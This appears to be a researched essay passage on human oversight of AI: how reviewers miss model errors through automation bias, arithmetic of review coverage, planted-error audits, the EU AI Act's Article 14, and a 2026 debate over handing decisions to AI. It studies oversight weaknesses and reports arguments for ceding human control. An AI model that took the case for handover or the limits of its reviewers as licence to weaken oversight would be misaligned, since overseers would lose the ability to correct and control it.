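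Somebody had already worked out how to measure each of the ten failures. An agent could therefore try a method, read the score and move on, whereas the judges in *TASTE* had to decide in advance which ideas were promising. With a good measure, trying many ideas can make up for poor taste in choosing them. If only 5% of an agent's ideas work and it tries 50, it has a 92% chance of finding at least one that does. A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time, but who has time for only three, has a 49% chance.

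An agent that tries more ideas also needs a stricter measure. Suppose the measure wrongly passes 5% of the ideas that don't work. Of the agent's 50 ideas, two or three will work and another two or three will only appear to, so about half of its apparent successes will be false. The researcher with three ideas would rarely get a false success. A measure of deception, for example, is also itself a specification, and it may not capture what people mean by deception.

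A team that wants to make a chatbot more honest could have agents propose methods and a program score them. People would decide beforehand what the program should count as dishonest, and would read a sample of the conversations that scored well. A model from another developer could search the rest for dishonest replies that the program had scored well, once the team had measured how many known cases that model misses.

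## How human checking fails and how to arrange it

Reading a sample of a model's conversations helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with them. People often don't, especially when a machine has already assessed the conversations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag and to follow recommendations that contradict the evidence in front of them.

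*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this bias in 27 radiologists. They graded mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologist's experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
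| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the grades right when the suggestion was wrong. A hospital that relies on radiologists to catch the software's mistakes should expect them to catch far fewer than their usual accuracy suggests.

People may also judge a chatbot's answers by how convincing they sound, and so accept a fluent false answer or doubt a curt correct one. Training a model on the approval of hurried raters can make its wrong answers even more convincing.

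Warnings seem to help somewhat. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly wrong or badly wrong, some with a warning about hallucinations. The warning made people better at spotting the false answers without significantly lowering their trust in the genuine ones. A warning may work less well on someone who has seen it above every answer for a year.

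### Whether people and models do better together

A reviewer who misses many errors may still be useful. To find out, researchers have to test the person alone, the model alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary.

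On average, combinations of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both the person and the AI where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). The contrast is clear in the work of one team that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. The last column gives the score of someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI, assuming that the person's errors were independent of the AI's.

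| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Best possible choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

People achieved most of the possible gain with birds, but with hotel reviews they would have done better by accepting every AI suggestion. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that human checking works worst where people need the most help.

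Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again outperformed people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the combination scored 0.35 lower than the better of the two working alone.

AI agents searched for these papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Even if they found no errors in 30 papers, the true error rate could be almost 10%. A second agent, built on a different family of models, checked more, but the researchers accept that different models may make similar errors. The exact figures are therefore somewhat uncertain, though their similarity to those of the earlier review is reassuring.

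Neither review shows that combining people and AI is a bad idea in general. In more than 95% of the systems in the earlier review, the AI made a suggestion and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. The newer review found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

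### Believing that one understands

A reviewer can also misjudge how well she understands what she is reviewing. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warn that scientists who trust AI tools may believe they understand more about the world than they do. A biologist whose software predicts how a protein folds may wrongly think she knows why it folds that way, which is called an illusion of explanatory depth. A psychologist who replaces her participants with a language model may think she is exploring every hypothesis when she is exploring only those she can test with the model. Scientists may also think a tool is neutral, although its output reflects the viewpoints in its training data and those of its developers.

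Messeri and Crockett argue that better models won't fix this, and that more convincing ones may make it worse. People rely on what others know, and this works well as long as those others approach problems in different ways. If a whole field adopts the same few tools, its members will tend to ask the same kinds of questions and miss the same mistakes, so a colleague's agreement becomes weaker evidence. They conclude that science could "produce more but understand less".

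Their paper argues from research on how people trust experts and machines. It doesn't measure how common these illusions are among scientists, and it explicitly allows for using AI in research. But people do overestimate how well they understand things. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips lower after trying to explain how the devices work. A manager can test reviewers the same way, by occasionally asking them to explain, without looking at the model's explanation, an answer they have approved.

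### How much a review catches

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 2% of them wrong, and a reviewer reads a random fifth. The 200 answers she reads will contain about 4 of the 20 errors. If she catches 70% of the errors she reads, she will find 2.8 of them, or about 3 of the 20. The general rule is

share of errors caught = share of errors that reach the reviewer × share of those that she notices

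which here is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%. After all this work, the error rate has fallen from 2% to about 1.7%.

She may even do harm. If she wrongly "corrects" 5% of the 196 right answers she reads, she will create about 10 errors while removing 3. Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of errors she notices and f the share of right answers she spoils. If she also fixes every error she notices, her review reduces the number of errors only if

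f < d × e/(1 − e)

With d at 70%, a reviewer of a model that is wrong 20% of the time can spoil up to 17.5% of the right answers before doing more harm than good. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, the limit is 1.4%. This may help explain why people in the experiments improved the results of the weaker systems and worsened those of the stronger ones. An organisation can avoid much of the damage if a reviewer's objection triggers a second check instead of replacing the model's answer.

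The 70% also varies. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer who hasn't seen an error for a week may well stop expecting one, although reading a report is a different task from scanning a bag.

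The table shows how better arrangements might change the result. Only the first row follows from the numbers above. The other rows assume that the riskiest fifth of the answers contains 60% of the errors, and that each further change raises the share of errors she notices by ten percentage points.

| What the reviewer does | Errors in the 200 answers she reads | Share she notices | Errors caught, out of 20 |
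|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a random fifth | 4 | 70% | 2.8 |
| Reads the riskiest fifth | 12 | 70% | 8.4 |
| Also gives her own answer before seeing the model's | 12 | 80% | 9.6 |
| Also has her own evidence | 12 | 90% | 10.8 |

In this example, choosing cases by risk makes by far the biggest difference. Lång and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 80,033 women. Software gave each mammogram a risk score, and two radiologists read the riskiest ones while a single radiologist read the rest. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women this way, compared with 5.1 when two of them read every mammogram, and did 44% fewer readings. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the choice of cases can't explain all of the improvement.

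If an organisation selects cases for human review by risk, the selection is only as good as its measure of risk. If it uses the model's stated confidence, reviewers will never see the errors made with high confidence. It should therefore choose part of the sample at random and add the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, whatever the model's confidence.

One way to counter automation bias is to hide the model's answer until the reviewer has given her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept a suggestion. In their experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so staff who can choose their own tools may avoid them. Hiding the answer also requires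 a question that the reviewer can answer alone, so it isn't practical for checking a 40-page report.

Planting known errors among the answers measures how many errors the reviewer notices, though it doesn't catch any real ones. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. If a supervisor plants 20 errors and the reviewer finds 14, she catches about 70% of errors, give or take 20 points. The supervisor can then estimate how many real errors remain. If the reviewer has found 3 real errors in a random fifth of 1,000 answers, there were probably about 3/(0.2 × 0.7), or 21, in the full set. The calculation doesn't work if the answers were chosen by risk, and it will underestimate the number of real errors if the planted ones are easier to spot.

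Planted errors also let reviewers learn, because someone can tell them straight away what they missed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people had no practice and never found out which answers were right. Where people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). Where people got both, the pair tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate rests on only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. No experiment had varied only the feedback, so it may not be the cause of the difference, but it is easy enough to provide that it is worth trying.

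The last row of the table concerns evidence that doesn't come from the model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2023), 80 people checked factual claims, some with explanations from a language model and others with search results. Both groups were about equally accurate, and those who read the explanations were faster. But when the explanations were wrong, which is when a checker needs other evidence, readers relied on them too much.

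Looking things up takes time, however. If it doubles the time per answer, our reviewer can read only 100 answers instead of 200. Suppose the riskiest 100 contain 8 of the errors. Even if she caught all 8, she would do slightly worse than by reading the riskiest 200 quickly and catching 8.4. Thorough checking is still better if the errors a quick reader can't see, such as an outdated maximum dose, are also the most dangerous.

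### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This two-person rule has exceptions for some police, border and asylum work.

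Like the Act's rules on data, these duties will not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

The main criticism of such duties is that they can give false assurance. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what these policies ask of them. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the official who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly warns against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop in research.

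Article 14 is open to this criticism, since it sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch, and an overseer who is aware of a bias may still give in to it. A company could appoint the reviewer who finds 3 of 20 errors and describe its system as overseen. But the article does require oversight to be effective, and regulators could enforce this by asking companies how many planted errors their overseers catch.

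### If models are more accurate than people

Better methods of review help only while people have something to add. If a model is more accurate than anyone who could check it, some of the usual reasons for human judgement get weaker, but others never depended on accuracy.

People may still make different mistakes from the model's. If a model gets 99% of yes-or-no questions right and a person gets 90% right, with independent errors, they will disagree on 10.8% of the questions. The model will be right in 92% of those disagreements, so the person should not overrule it. But the disagreements contain nine-tenths of the model's errors, so they are well worth checking more closely. If the model's accuracy rises to 99.99%, only about one disagreement in 1,100 will involve a model error, and few organisations will pay to find it.

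This argument supports any checker whose errors are independent of the model's, and that checker could be another model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that people and models may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions, so human errors may not be independent. The argument is still a good reason for human checking for now, at least where people have their own evidence, but it gets weaker as models improve.

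Accurate prediction doesn't settle what to ask or what to value. A model could predict perfectly what a bypass would do to a town's traffic and to the wood beside it, and the town would still have to decide how much the wood is worth. The model might also predict how the residents would vote after careful thought, but their decision would be what made the prediction correct, so they would keep the authority to decide. This argument doesn't apply to most of what people check, such as dates, doses and sums, because those aren't questions of value.

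The need for accountability doesn't depend on a system's accuracy either. Someone who loses a job or a benefit is entitled to an explanation from a person who can change the decision and who faces consequences for making it carelessly. Nobody can fine a model or vote it out of office. This is a strong reason to put a person in charge of whether and how to use a system, with the power to withdraw it, but a poor reason to have a clerk approve 500 decisions a day, because she would take the blame for mistakes she had no time to find.

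People also need practice to be able to check things later. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, expect the problem to be wider, because AI lets people hand over thinking in a way that earlier technologies did not.

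A skill is worth keeping for this reason only if people may need it, and hardly anyone needs to work out square roots by hand. The skill of checking systems that everyone relies on seems worth keeping, and keeping it needn't require much. If the person in the earlier example handled 50 of every 1,000 cases alone, errors would rise from 10 to 14.5. If she instead worked through those 50 for practice while customers received the model's answers, the practice would take only her time, and her disagreements with the model would point to possible errors.

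### The case for handing over more decisions

Human checking can cause deaths as well as prevent them. If an AI makes better medical decisions than doctors, and doctors make the results worse when they have the final say, some patients will die because a person was in charge. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes a general version of this argument. According to this argument, if AI had proved better than people at tasks like curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in control. Its supporters say, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, if at all.

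Axios published the article on November 25, 2026, and it started a public dispute. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, it reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI. Mills noted that Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. A spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

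Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that people have defended autocracy for millennia by claiming it decides better or faster, and that even if this were true, it would not justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He thought the same argument applied word for word to government by AI. He had mixed views on automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said it would save many lives, but he also saw reasons to limit it, including lost jobs and the danger of letting AI build its successors with too little supervision. He added that people may not be able to trust AI's work on AI safety.

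Other executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer in exchange for all human agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism.

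On the record, the three chief figures all reject government by AI, and all of their companies automate tasks. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that governing and automating tasks are becoming harder to separate. A system that ranks patients for organ transplants is carrying out a task, but whoever decides how it weighs a child's life against an older person's is governing. The argument from self-driving cars is strongest where people agree on what a good outcome is and can count the bad ones. Crashes fit that description fairly well, but the transplant list doesn't, because people disagree about what a good outcome is, and more accurate predictions of who will survive would not settle that disagreement.

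Competition may affect whether people stay involved more than anyone's opinion does. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay giving his own views rather than the company's, Dean Ball imagines a firm whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people, even people assisted by AI. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers will have a strong incentive to stop being involved, whether or not they think they should. Ball considers the resulting loss of human control outrageous. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he defends human control on the ground that people built civilisation, which is a claim about people's standing rather than their accuracy. The student magazine finds this defence inadequate because he gives no role to virtue or value in the society he wants to preserve.

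The commentator thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent systems. The only alternative thezvi knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building them. Less capable systems leave more room for choice, but Ball's argument applies to them too. A firm that pays people to check its model's answers will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may have to stop unless customers or the law require the rival to check too.
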